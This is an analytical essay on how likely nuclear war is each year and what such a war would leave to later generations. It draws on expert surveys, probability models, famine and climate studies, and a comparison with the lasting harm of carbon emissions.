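Earlier surveys covered different events, which partly explains why their results differ. In 1997, the median estimate among 11 experts was a 29 per cent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7 per cent a year. In 2005, the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. Their median answer was 20 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year, and no attack occurred in that time. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year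 period. The median nuclear expert gave 8 per cent, and the median superforecaster 4 per cent.

Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war tend to be lower for more severe wars. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) converts the answers to a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes into yearly chances of 0.39 per cent for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people, 0.12 per cent for at least a billion, and 0.011 per cent for human extinction. Two figures for "nuclear war" can therefore differ without conflicting if they refer to wars of different severity.

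Other researchers have tried to build an estimate from events that have already happened. In 2008 Martin Hellman divided the path from a crisis to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia into steps, which Baum and colleagues describe:

yearly risk = (dangerous events per year) × (chance that one becomes a major crisis) × (chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use) × (chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war)

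Hellman counted three dangerous events in about fifty years, or 0.06 a year. One of them, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, became a major crisis, so he set the next term at one third. There is no record from which to estimate the last two terms, so he let each range from 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the terms gives a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The method uses events that stopped short of war, but there is very little data. Baum and colleagues note that if history had gone slightly differently, Hellman might have counted one event, or five.

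Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied similar reasoning to false alarms. In their model, duty officers assess a warning of attack and may pass it to a more senior conference, then to one that briefs the president, who may decide to launch. Their median estimate of the chance that a war between the United States and Russia starts by mistake is 0.9 per cent a year, according to Rethink Priorities, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Over a century, that range runs from a 2 per cent chance to near certainty.

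Rethink Priorities combined the historical record, expert surveys and professional forecasts to estimate a 1.1 per cent yearly chance of any nuclear war, and a 0.38 per cent yearly chance of one between the United States and Russia. It calls these numbers "deceptively precise". One input is the historical rate of one nuclear war in 74 years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. That war was the Second World War, which is a poor guide to wars between nuclear powers because only one country had the bomb when it ended and nobody could retaliate.

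| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 11 experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.68% | 49% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 89% |
| Hellman's model, 2008 | Full-scale US–Russian war after a crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Barrett's model, 2013 | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.9% | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
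| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 0.11% | 10% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | Over 10 million people die | 0.25% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million people die | 0.05% | 5% |

### Dangerous years and quiet years

All these conversions assume the same risk every year, but the real risk probably comes in bursts. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and one in two. One year with a risk of one in three adds about as much to the cumulative risk as forty years at 1 per cent. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century, but one year at Kennedy's lower figure would raise that to 40 per cent.

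Forecasts of nuclear weapon use changed quickly in the autumn of 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. The paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several of them because a nuclear war could delay advanced AI. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Six weeks later another group, Good Judgment, gave 5 per cent. Samotsvety gave only a 1.6 per cent chance of a nuclear war that spread beyond Ukraine.

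American intelligence agencies reportedly spoke of a 50 per cent chance that year, but only under a condition that accounts describe differently. According to Bunn, it was a Ukrainian advance that threatened Crimea. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which relies on the journalist Bob Woodward, it was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. A yearly risk would also have to include the chance of that situation arising. Bunn's list of dangerous moments continues to 2025, when India and Pakistan fought the first large air, missile and drone battle between nuclear-armed states.

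If most of the danger comes in a few bad years, long quiet stretches add little to the cumulative risk and are poor evidence about the next crisis.

### What eighty years without a nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but Rendall argued that fifty-odd years without nuclear use were not long enough to confirm that deterrence is stable. Rendall was answering Kenneth Waltz, an optimist about deterrence, who thought the record should embarrass the pessimists. Waltz recalled that in 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow had called it a "statistical fact" that someone would use the weapons within ten years, and remarked sarcastically that fifty-odd years were apparently too short a test.

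If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been about 1 in 4,600. At 5 per cent, it would have been 1.7 per cent. Yearly risks this high are hard to believe after eighty years without nuclear war, and Snow's estimate was higher still. But at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years is 45 per cent, so its absence is not surprising. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent.

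Steward (2017) came to the same conclusion in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, finding the record consistent with an average of one nuclear war between rivals every hundred years. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament used a rough statistical rule for events that have never happened. It sets the highest plausible yearly risk at 3 divided by the number of years observed, which is 3.75 per cent for eighty years.

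Rendall illustrated the same point with Russian roulette. Nye had argued that a pistol with six chambers is very different from one with a hundred. Rendall agreed, provided that the player pulls the trigger only a few times, but states play the game of nuclear deterrence every day. A yearly risk of 1 per cent is like pulling the trigger once a day on a pistol with about 36,000 chambers. After eighty years without a shot, nobody could be sure whether the pistol had 36,000 chambers or 360,000, because even one with 36,000 has a 45 per cent chance of not firing in that time.

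Decades without a nuclear war are evidence for a lower yearly risk. Suppose that someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with each risk. After eighty years, about 99 of the 500 more dangerous worlds and 462 of the 500 safer ones have had no nuclear war. Someone in one of these worlds should therefore put the chance that the risk is 2 per cent at 99 out of 561, or about 18 per cent, down from 50 per cent.

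The evidence has cut the probability that the yearly risk is 2 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent, from 50 to 18 per cent. Over the next century, a yearly risk of 2 per cent adds up to a cumulative risk of 87 per cent, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to 9.5 per cent. Weighted by the new probabilities, the cumulative risk is about 23 per cent, and two thirds of it comes from the 2 per cent case, even though that case is less likely.

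The result also depends on the person's starting belief. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the higher risk in 1945 would still be 66 per cent sure of it after eighty years without nuclear war. Those years also hardly help to tell apart risks that are closer together. If someone started with even odds between yearly risks of 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the chance of the higher one would fall only to 42 per cent.

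Evidence from wars in general supports the same conclusion. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the decades since the Second World War have been unusually peaceful. Its simple model, fitted to wars since 1823, assumes that the chance of a large war never changes. Most of the simulated histories contain a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one after 1940. Chance alone could therefore have produced that peace, though nuclear weapons may still have helped to keep it. The model also gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

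The record of years without nuclear war may also understate the risk, because people can only look back on a past that someone survived. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone alive would see a record without one, whether the yearly risk was high or low, so the record would not be evidence either way. For this reason, Baum and colleagues think the true risk is higher than the record suggests. How much higher depends on how deadly the wars would be. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, holds that no credible nuclear war would wipe out humanity. If he is right, the years without nuclear war keep much of their value as evidence.

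### Luck and the close calls

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and historians disagree about how close these came to causing one. In 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain, and the submarine was never close to firing.

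*The nuclear gamble*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, reports on a project that examined nuclear close calls in newly available archives. The project's leader, Benoît Pelopidas, concludes that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions partly through luck, and not because deterrence worked perfectly. Technical failures and breaches of the rules sometimes prevented a disaster that the official safeguards would not have stopped.

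Many writers resist this conclusion because careful people managed these crises. Rendall thinks they overlook that luck and skill can both play a part. Airline passengers land safely mainly because of the pilot and good engineering, but even an airline with excellent pilots cannot expect to fly forever without an accident.

The close calls may also mean that existing checks are good at catching errors. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty when it had only detected the rising moon. Officers realised the mistake because no other system was sounding an alarm. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the false alarms ended this way, but calls this very weak evidence that the checks work well.

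By a rough calculation, the typical incident on the list was probably not very close to war, although a few may have been. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 1 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 55 per cent. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance, it would have been less than 5 per cent. The Cuban missile crisis is the most likely to have come close, but the people who managed it did not agree about the danger. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, estimated 26 years later that the chance of war had been no more than 1 in 100.

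### Should anyone put a number on it?

Scouras doubts that any of these figures is very reliable. In the Lugar survey, answers to the question about the next ten years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Only 18 of the 79 experts chose the most popular range, 1 to 9 per cent. At most one range can contain the true figure, so most of the experts must have been wrong. He also noticed that people who estimate by intuition tend to choose 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which suggests that they cannot make finer distinctions that way.

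Baum and colleagues' model covers 14 ways a nuclear war might begin and could have produced a total probability, but they chose not to put numbers into it. They thought doing so would take too much guesswork and the answer would probably be badly wrong.

Estimates of the chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear war vary enormously. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops with 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each participant read about imaginary crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died, and estimated the chance of escalation at each step up to a nuclear strike on an American state. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be about eleven seconds by one participant's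 figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Some of this spread is meaningless, because forecasts of 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a million billion both mean that the event will not happen. But many of the gaps were real disagreements, and expertise did not explain them. There have also been too few nuclear wars for forecasters to learn by comparing their predictions with outcomes, or for anyone else to check their accuracy. Williams and colleagues admit that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting concerns events one to six months away, while they asked forecasters to look 21 years ahead.

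Leaders rely on rough probabilities even when analysts refuse to give numbers. Williams and colleagues recall that before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30 per cent. They described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", and he reportedly thought the odds were good. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state until January 2025, said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent was extremely serious. Fear of escalation was one reason his government was reluctant to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. Leaders who act on such judgements are better off with explicit figures, which others can challenge.

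A wide range reflects the uncertainty about the yearly risk better than a single figure, and it still supports some conclusions. Rendall says only that the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. If he means closer in powers of ten, his claim allows any risk above 1 in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to only 1 per cent over a century. His claim is enough to show that deterrence will eventually fail if the yearly risk stays constant, but not who will be alive when it does. At 2 per cent a year, the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent in 35 years, when most of today's young people will still be alive. At 0.02 per cent, the lowest figure in Hellman's range, that takes about 3,500 years.

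## What a nuclear war would leave to later generations

The first victims of a nuclear war, whenever it happens, would be the people alive at the time, Rendall's generation H. The comparison with climate change depends on how many later generations the war would also harm. Carbon dioxide keeps the planet hotter for centuries after people release it, whereas a war might burden two generations or twenty, or leave no later generations at all.

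Much of the harm to later generations would depend on the size of the war. In a limited war, two regional powers such as India and Pakistan fire up to several hundred weapons. In a large exchange, the United States and Russia fire thousands at each other and each other's allies.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion ignites flammable material for kilometres around, and its blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. Where enough fuel lies close together, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air lifts smoke high into the sky. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight.

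The soot's effect depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the dry and stable layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, it can stay for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the air around them, and the warm air carries them higher. The soot spreads around the world and blocks some of the sunlight. Land cools quickly, less water evaporates, less rain falls, and the growing season becomes too short for crops to ripen.

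Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, has studied this chain for decades. In April 2026 he told a meeting at the United Nations that starvation after a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, according to *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament.

Robock's group and its collaborators published the best-known famine estimates in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, then fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into models of four staple crops and sea fishing. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan. The largest represents a war with attacks on cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. The smallest bombs in these scenarios, at 15 kilotons, are about as powerful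 as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of humanity without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
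| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries studied in 2010. The calculation assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories each a day, and the rest get nothing.

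Even the smallest war would cut the calories from the four crops by an average of 7 per cent over five years, a bigger fall than any since worldwide records began in 1961. After the largest war, farmland would be up to 14.8°C colder and harvests would fall by about 90 per cent. By comparison, the whole planet was on average about 5°C colder during the last ice age than it is now.

The cooling would do most damage to farms in the north. In the worst scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, Russia would have 89 per cent less food in the second year and Britain 72 per cent less. India would have 18 per cent less and Pakistan 16 per cent less, though these figures exclude the bombs' direct damage to farms, roads and ports. Most of the hungry would live in countries that took no part in the war.

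Whether people starve after a limited war also depends on how they share food. If everyone shared equally, ate the crops now fed to livestock and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough food for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but with 150 million tonnes no way of sharing would feed everyone. Equal sharing is hard to imagine, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though farms grew more than enough. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which could reduce the famine, but it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make it worse.

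Nearly all the famine deaths would come within a few years of the war, so the famine would mostly kill people already born. Later generations would suffer from the damage it did to the society they inherited.

### How much soot would rise

The Rutgers group starts its climate simulations with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubted it would rise that high. In 2018 they simulated the fireballs, fires and climate effects of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. In the simulation, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather would remove it. The effect on global temperature was small and faded within five years.

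The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, as the Rutgers group had done, and found similar cooling. The two groups therefore agree about what soot does in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much a burning city would send there.

Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos fire simulation used a suburban part of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than the centre of a crowded South Asian city. The Los Alamos team replied that more fuel did not change its conclusion. A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied the amount of fuel and found that with little fuel the smoke stayed low and soon disappeared, but with dense fuel it rose high enough to cool the planet for several years.

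Large real fires provide some evidence for each side. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. But it contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the fires produced huge amounts of black smoke, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere.

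The dispute matters most for limited wars. If the Rutgers group overestimates the soot from a large exchange tenfold, 15 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere rather than 150 million. That is still almost as much as in the second row of the table, where more than 900 million people run out of food. The same correction to the smallest war would leave half a million tonnes, which would probably not cause a global famine.

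The figure of 150 million tonnes is probably too high for a war in which the United States and Russia attack only each other's forces. If they also attacked cities across Europe and Asia, the total could reach 180 million tonnes or more.

The National Academies did not settle the question. Their committee did no modelling of its own and gave no outcome for any of the four wars it defined, which involve 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticised many older studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals, and some for assuming that states would fire all their warheads, when about half is more likely. The committee's largest war has fewer than half the warheads of the largest in the Rutgers study.

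The committee found that fires are among the least certain steps in predicting the effects of a nuclear war. Researchers know little about how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how high the smoke would climb, and the uncertainty grows with each later step. The committee recommended that several research teams simulate the same war scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

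### How long the physical effects last

The effects that would cause most of the deaths are among the shortest-lived. The table gives results for the smallest and largest amounts of soot, both starting high in the atmosphere.

| Effect | Limited war (5 million tonnes) | Large exchange (150 million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling over farmland | About a decade, 1.5°C at worst | More than a decade, 14.8°C at worst |
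| Loss of ozone | 12 years, 25% at worst | 15 years, 75% at worst |
| Changes in the ocean | Many decades, longer in places | Decades at the surface, centuries at depth |

Soot from a large nuclear exchange would heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. For the first few years, the soot itself would block much of the ultraviolet light, but as it cleared, the much thinner ozone layer would let more through. In the tropics, the ultraviolet index would stay above 35 for four years. The World Health Organization classes 11 and above as extreme, a level at which unprotected skin can burn within minutes.

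The ocean takes far longer to recover, because heat moves slowly through deep water. In *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022), the oceanographer Cheryl Harrison and her colleagues simulated how the soot would affect the sea. After a large exchange, the growth of marine plants, which feed almost everything else in the sea, fell by more than half worldwide. It started to recover after a decade but stayed below its old level for many decades more, according to Gruber (2022), a journal editor's summary of the work. Rutgers' *Nuclear War Would Rewire the Physical, Biological and Ecological States of Oceans* reports that fish stocks would shrink by about a fifth in the first decade.

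Changes to sea ice might last longest. Snider (2022) reports in *New study focuses on the impact of nuclear war on the oceans* that the ice would spread as far south as Shanghai and never shrink back to its old extent. Bright ice reflects sunlight, which helps keep the surrounding water cold. Harrison and her colleagues expect the change in the Arctic to last thousands of years, and call it a "Nuclear Little Ice Age".

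This is the least certain result. *A new ocean state after nuclear winter*, an early abstract of the research, describes Arctic ice at more than twice its former volume thirty years after the war and says this is probably a new stable state. The longer estimate depends on that state being stable. The National Academies also warn that predictions about the ocean rely on a single model of the Earth.

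Carbon dioxide already in the air would help melt the ice. Nuclear winter would only hide global warming for a time, because the gas would remain after the soot had gone. The war would probably cut later emissions by wrecking industry, but a person born fifty years after it would still inherit most of the warming caused by emissions before the war. The crop simulations leave this out because they hold the background climate at its level in 2000.

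Radioactive fallout is dangerous mainly in the first weeks. By a standard rule of thumb, its dose rate falls to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold, so the rate an hour after an explosion drops to about a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. Some substances last longer, including caesium-137, which crops can take up from the soil. It loses half its radioactivity every 30 years and takes about 300 years to fall to a thousandth. Heavily contaminated land near the targets could therefore be unsafe to farm for several generations, as land around some old test sites is. Fallout may do less damage through heredity. Decades of research on the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear sign of inherited harm.

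Most of the cooling and ozone loss would end within one generation (25 years) of the war. Fisheries would take two or three generations to recover, and land near the targets would take up to a dozen. The deep ocean and the Arctic might take longer, but far fewer people would notice.

### The United Nations review

The United Nations has not published a full study of these effects since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to examine the consequences of nuclear war "in the days, weeks and decades" that follow, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel's brief includes radiation, which the US National Academies had to leave out because their committee was instructed to cover only "non-fallout atmospheric effects" (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). But changes that last for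 centuries could fall outside the UN panel's brief too.

The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told diplomats in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) that one group studies the explosions, fires and climate, another the effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and a third the damage to economies and governments. The panel had twenty members at the time of Nakamitsu's *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November, describes the assessment as still under way. The panel will deliver its report to the General Assembly in 2027.

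Masao Tomonaga, a member of the panel and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters he hoped it would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Published estimates do not support the claim that every nuclear war would cause human extinction, or even that extinction is the most likely result of a large one.

### What survivors could rebuild

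Cities can recover quickly from a nuclear attack when the rest of the world is intact. Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s. The United States sent food and money, and Japan still had a government, farms, railways and universities. Most countries would still have all of these after a limited war today, though NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could send food prices soaring and cause water, power and government to fail far from the fighting.

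After a large nuclear exchange, there might be no rich country left to help. If average income fell by 80 per cent and then grew by 1.5 per cent a year, it would take 108 years, or about four generations, to return to its pre-war level. At 5 per cent a year, a rate some countries reached after the Second World War, it would take 33 years. Such fast growth usually involves copying technology from richer countries and selling goods to them, which would be difficult if those countries were in ruins.

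Population might take longer to recover. In the largest war the Rutgers group modelled, about 1.4 billion people would still have food. Growing by 1 per cent a year, they would need some 160 years to reach 6.7 billion again. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, the population took roughly two centuries to return to its old size. A smaller population is not necessarily poorer. Wages in parts of Europe rose after the plague because workers were scarce, but the plague, unlike a nuclear war, left buildings, fields and tools undamaged.

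The survivors would also have to preserve knowledge. Books and digital copies exist all over the world, so written knowledge, such as the laws of physics and the design of a water pump, would almost certainly survive. Skills are harder to replace, because people learn to run a power grid or a medicine factory by working with those who already know how. A large exchange would kill many people with these skills, and a famine that lasted years would leave the rest little time to teach.

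The loss of institutions may be the hardest to judge. Courts, elections and habits of cooperation between states took centuries to develop. Survivors might rebuild them or replace them with harsher institutions that lasted. The National Academies mention curtailed civil liberties as one possible result. Climate and crop models can't predict these changes, and past collapses are a limited guide because they were regional and neighbouring societies kept functioning.

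### Collapse and extinction

Some writers fear a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Past generations have already mined the most accessible coal and oil, so a society starting again would lack the cheap fuel that powered the first industrial revolution. Survivors might also fight over food with the remaining weapons, or suffer epidemics without medicines. A small, divided population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

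Survivors would still have refined metal in the ruins, domesticated crops, and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. Australia does unusually well in the Rutgers simulations because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Even if 99 per cent of people died, more than 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth three thousand years ago. To end the species, a war would have to wipe out every isolated, self-sufficient community, including those far from any target. Scouras thinks no credible nuclear war could do this.

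People who have estimated the chance of human extinction from nuclear war mostly find it low but not negligible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction, the median nuclear expert gave a 0.55 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.074 per cent. The same groups gave 8 and 4 per cent chances that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second suggests that the experts thought about one such catastrophe in fifteen would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in fifty. The 2008 survey that Rethink Priorities used implies about one in eleven for wars that kill at least a billion people. These ratios are rough because nobody directly asked the forecasters how likely such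 a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction or permanent collapse within the next century at about 1 in 1,000. He gave the same estimate for climate change.

Ranking threats by their effects in this century can give a different result. A commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health by the years of healthy life that people would lose to each between 2025 and 2100. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked above climate change. Stopping the count in 2100 leaves out most of the sea-level rise that past emissions have made unavoidable, and everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

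That second omission could outweigh everything else. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, a trillion more people would be born. If a large exchange had a one in fifty chance of ending the species, the expected loss would be 20 billion future lives, nearly four times the number who would go without food in the Rutgers group's largest war. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, though Schell and McMahan thought it was. Those who think it is not would count only the harm to people who live after the war, which would probably be heaviest in the first few generations.

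## Why past nuclear risk lapses and past emissions do not

A nuclear war would do lasting damage, but if a dangerous year passes without one, later generations inherit none of that damage. Each year's emissions, however, add to the harm they inherit.

Suppose that a country's missile-warning system is faulty throughout 2026 and engineers replace it on 31 December. In a second world, the system works properly all year. A mistaken launch in 2026 is more likely in the first world, but if no war starts in either, both enter 2027 in the same condition. Now suppose that a large coal-fired power station runs throughout 2026 and closes on 31 December, while in the second world it closed a year earlier. Both worlds enter 2027 with the same power stations, but people in the first have emitted about six million more tonnes of carbon dioxide, which will make the planet very slightly hotter for centuries.

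The danger from the faulty warning system was transient because it ended when people stopped running the system. A risk lapses in this way only if it meets two conditions. First, it must cause harm only through an event that may or may not happen. Second, if the period passes without that event, the chance of a later one must not depend on how high the earlier risk was. The yearly risk of nuclear war meets both conditions. Emissions fail the first because they cause harm without any further event. The carbon dioxide that people emit in 2026 will add about 0.02°C of warming, and roughly all of that warming will remain in 2126.

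A single choice can create nuclear risk in many later years, although Stärk calls the risks from past choices transient. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 carried a nuclear risk because both countries had decided decades earlier to build nuclear weapons. The danger from each past year is over, but those decisions will keep creating risk until the weapons are gone.

### Two meanings of "cumulative"

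The table shows how cumulative harm, which is an amount, differs from cumulative risk, which is a forecast. It assumes that emissions continue at the present rate, that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, and that there are no more emissions or nuclear weapons after the end of 2125.

| At the start of | Chance of nuclear war before 2126, if none has happened since 2026 | Warming from emissions since 2026 |
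|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% | 0°C |
| 2051 | 17% | 0.5°C |
| 2076 | 12% | 1.0°C |
| 2101 | 6% | 1.5°C |
| 2126 | 0% | 1.9°C |

The chance of a nuclear war in the rest of the century shrinks each year because fewer dangerous years remain. A scientist in 2126 could measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but could not detect the past hundred years of nuclear danger if there had been no war. Historians might still conclude that people had run a 22 per cent risk and blame them for it, though whether running the risk wronged anyone is a separate question.

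### The cohort born in 2126

If emissions continued at the present rate for a century, a person born in 2126 would inherit a climate about 1.9°C hotter than today's from carbon dioxide alone (likely range 1.2 to 2.7°C). Emissions will probably not stay at that rate for so long. If they fell in a straight line to zero over the century, the extra warming would be about 1°C (0.6 to 1.4°C). Either way, this person will almost certainly inherit a hotter planet, unless people learn to remove carbon dioxide on an enormous scale.

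If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, a child born in 2126 has a 22 per cent chance of being born after one. That yearly risk is the median expert estimate in the survey by Williams and colleagues, and it refers to wars that kill more than 10 million people. The 22 per cent includes a 5 per cent chance that the war happened less than 25 years before the birth, in which case the ozone layer might still be thin and farms still recovering. The other 17 per cent covers earlier wars, after which the child would mostly inherit the slower damage, such as a poorer economy or weaker institutions.

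In the remaining 78 per cent of cases, no war has occurred. Because the nuclear powers have disarmed, this cohort faces no nuclear risk, provided that nobody rebuilds the weapons. A century of nuclear danger has not harmed these people through war.

A planner in 2026 could sensibly choose between policies by multiplying the harm of a nuclear war by its 22 per cent probability and comparing the result with the harm from warming. But the result does not describe the life of anyone born in 2126, because by then the war will either have happened or not.

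### Why the danger returns every year

If the nuclear powers kept their weapons after 2125, people born in 2126 would face the same yearly risk of nuclear war as people today, even after a century without one. Over an 80-year life, their chance of a nuclear war would be 18 per cent.

Each generation faces nuclear risk anew because it inherits the conditions that cause that risk. The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Nuclear risks and long-term peacekeeping* (2025) says that every generation inherits the "unfinished dangers" of earlier ones, and that keeping nuclear stockpiles exposes later people to "risks they did not consent to and cannot easily escape".

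Nuclear weapons need constant renewal. Most modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so an unmaintained arsenal would become unreliable within a few decades. In the same issue of the journal, Susi Snyder studies the companies that produce and maintain the American, British and French arsenals, and concludes that their influence on the debate gives governments a regular incentive to keep the weapons. Carbon dioxide that has already been emitted stays in the air without any maintenance, even if every oil company closes.

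People therefore keep choosing to retain nuclear weapons, and many of them benefit from doing so. Rendall wrote in 2007 that deterrence gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed". Each generation can accept that bargain and pass the weapons on to the next, which faces the same choice.

Rivalries between states outlast particular weapons, and a state that dismantled every warhead would still know how to make one. Rendall argues that the end of the Cold War was a rare chance to change the relations between states that make the weapons dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made dramatic overtures to the West, partly out of concern about nuclear war. In Rendall's account, the Western powers did not reciprocate, and NATO expanded towards Russia's borders instead. He also says that Vladimir Putin has since taken "a blowtorch to arms control". People can disagree about how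 to divide the blame, but today's young Russians and Americans caused neither failure and live with the resulting danger.

The yearly risk that people inherit can also rise. Ord recalls that when he was writing *The Precipice*, nuclear war seemed like "a forgotten menace" and he had to remind readers that it could still happen. His later update has a section on the heightened chance of one. The Intergenerational Justice Review's editors note that nine leaders now control nuclear weapons, and doubt that nine people can be as predictable as the two who mattered most in the Cold War.

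Careful management can keep the yearly risk of nuclear war low without ending it. Stärk calls this approach guardianship: each generation hands responsibility for the weapons to the next without a sustained commitment to disarm. She argues that it cannot prevent nuclear war in the long run. She is right if some yearly risk always remains, but very good guardianship could delay war for many centuries.

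### State risks and transition risks

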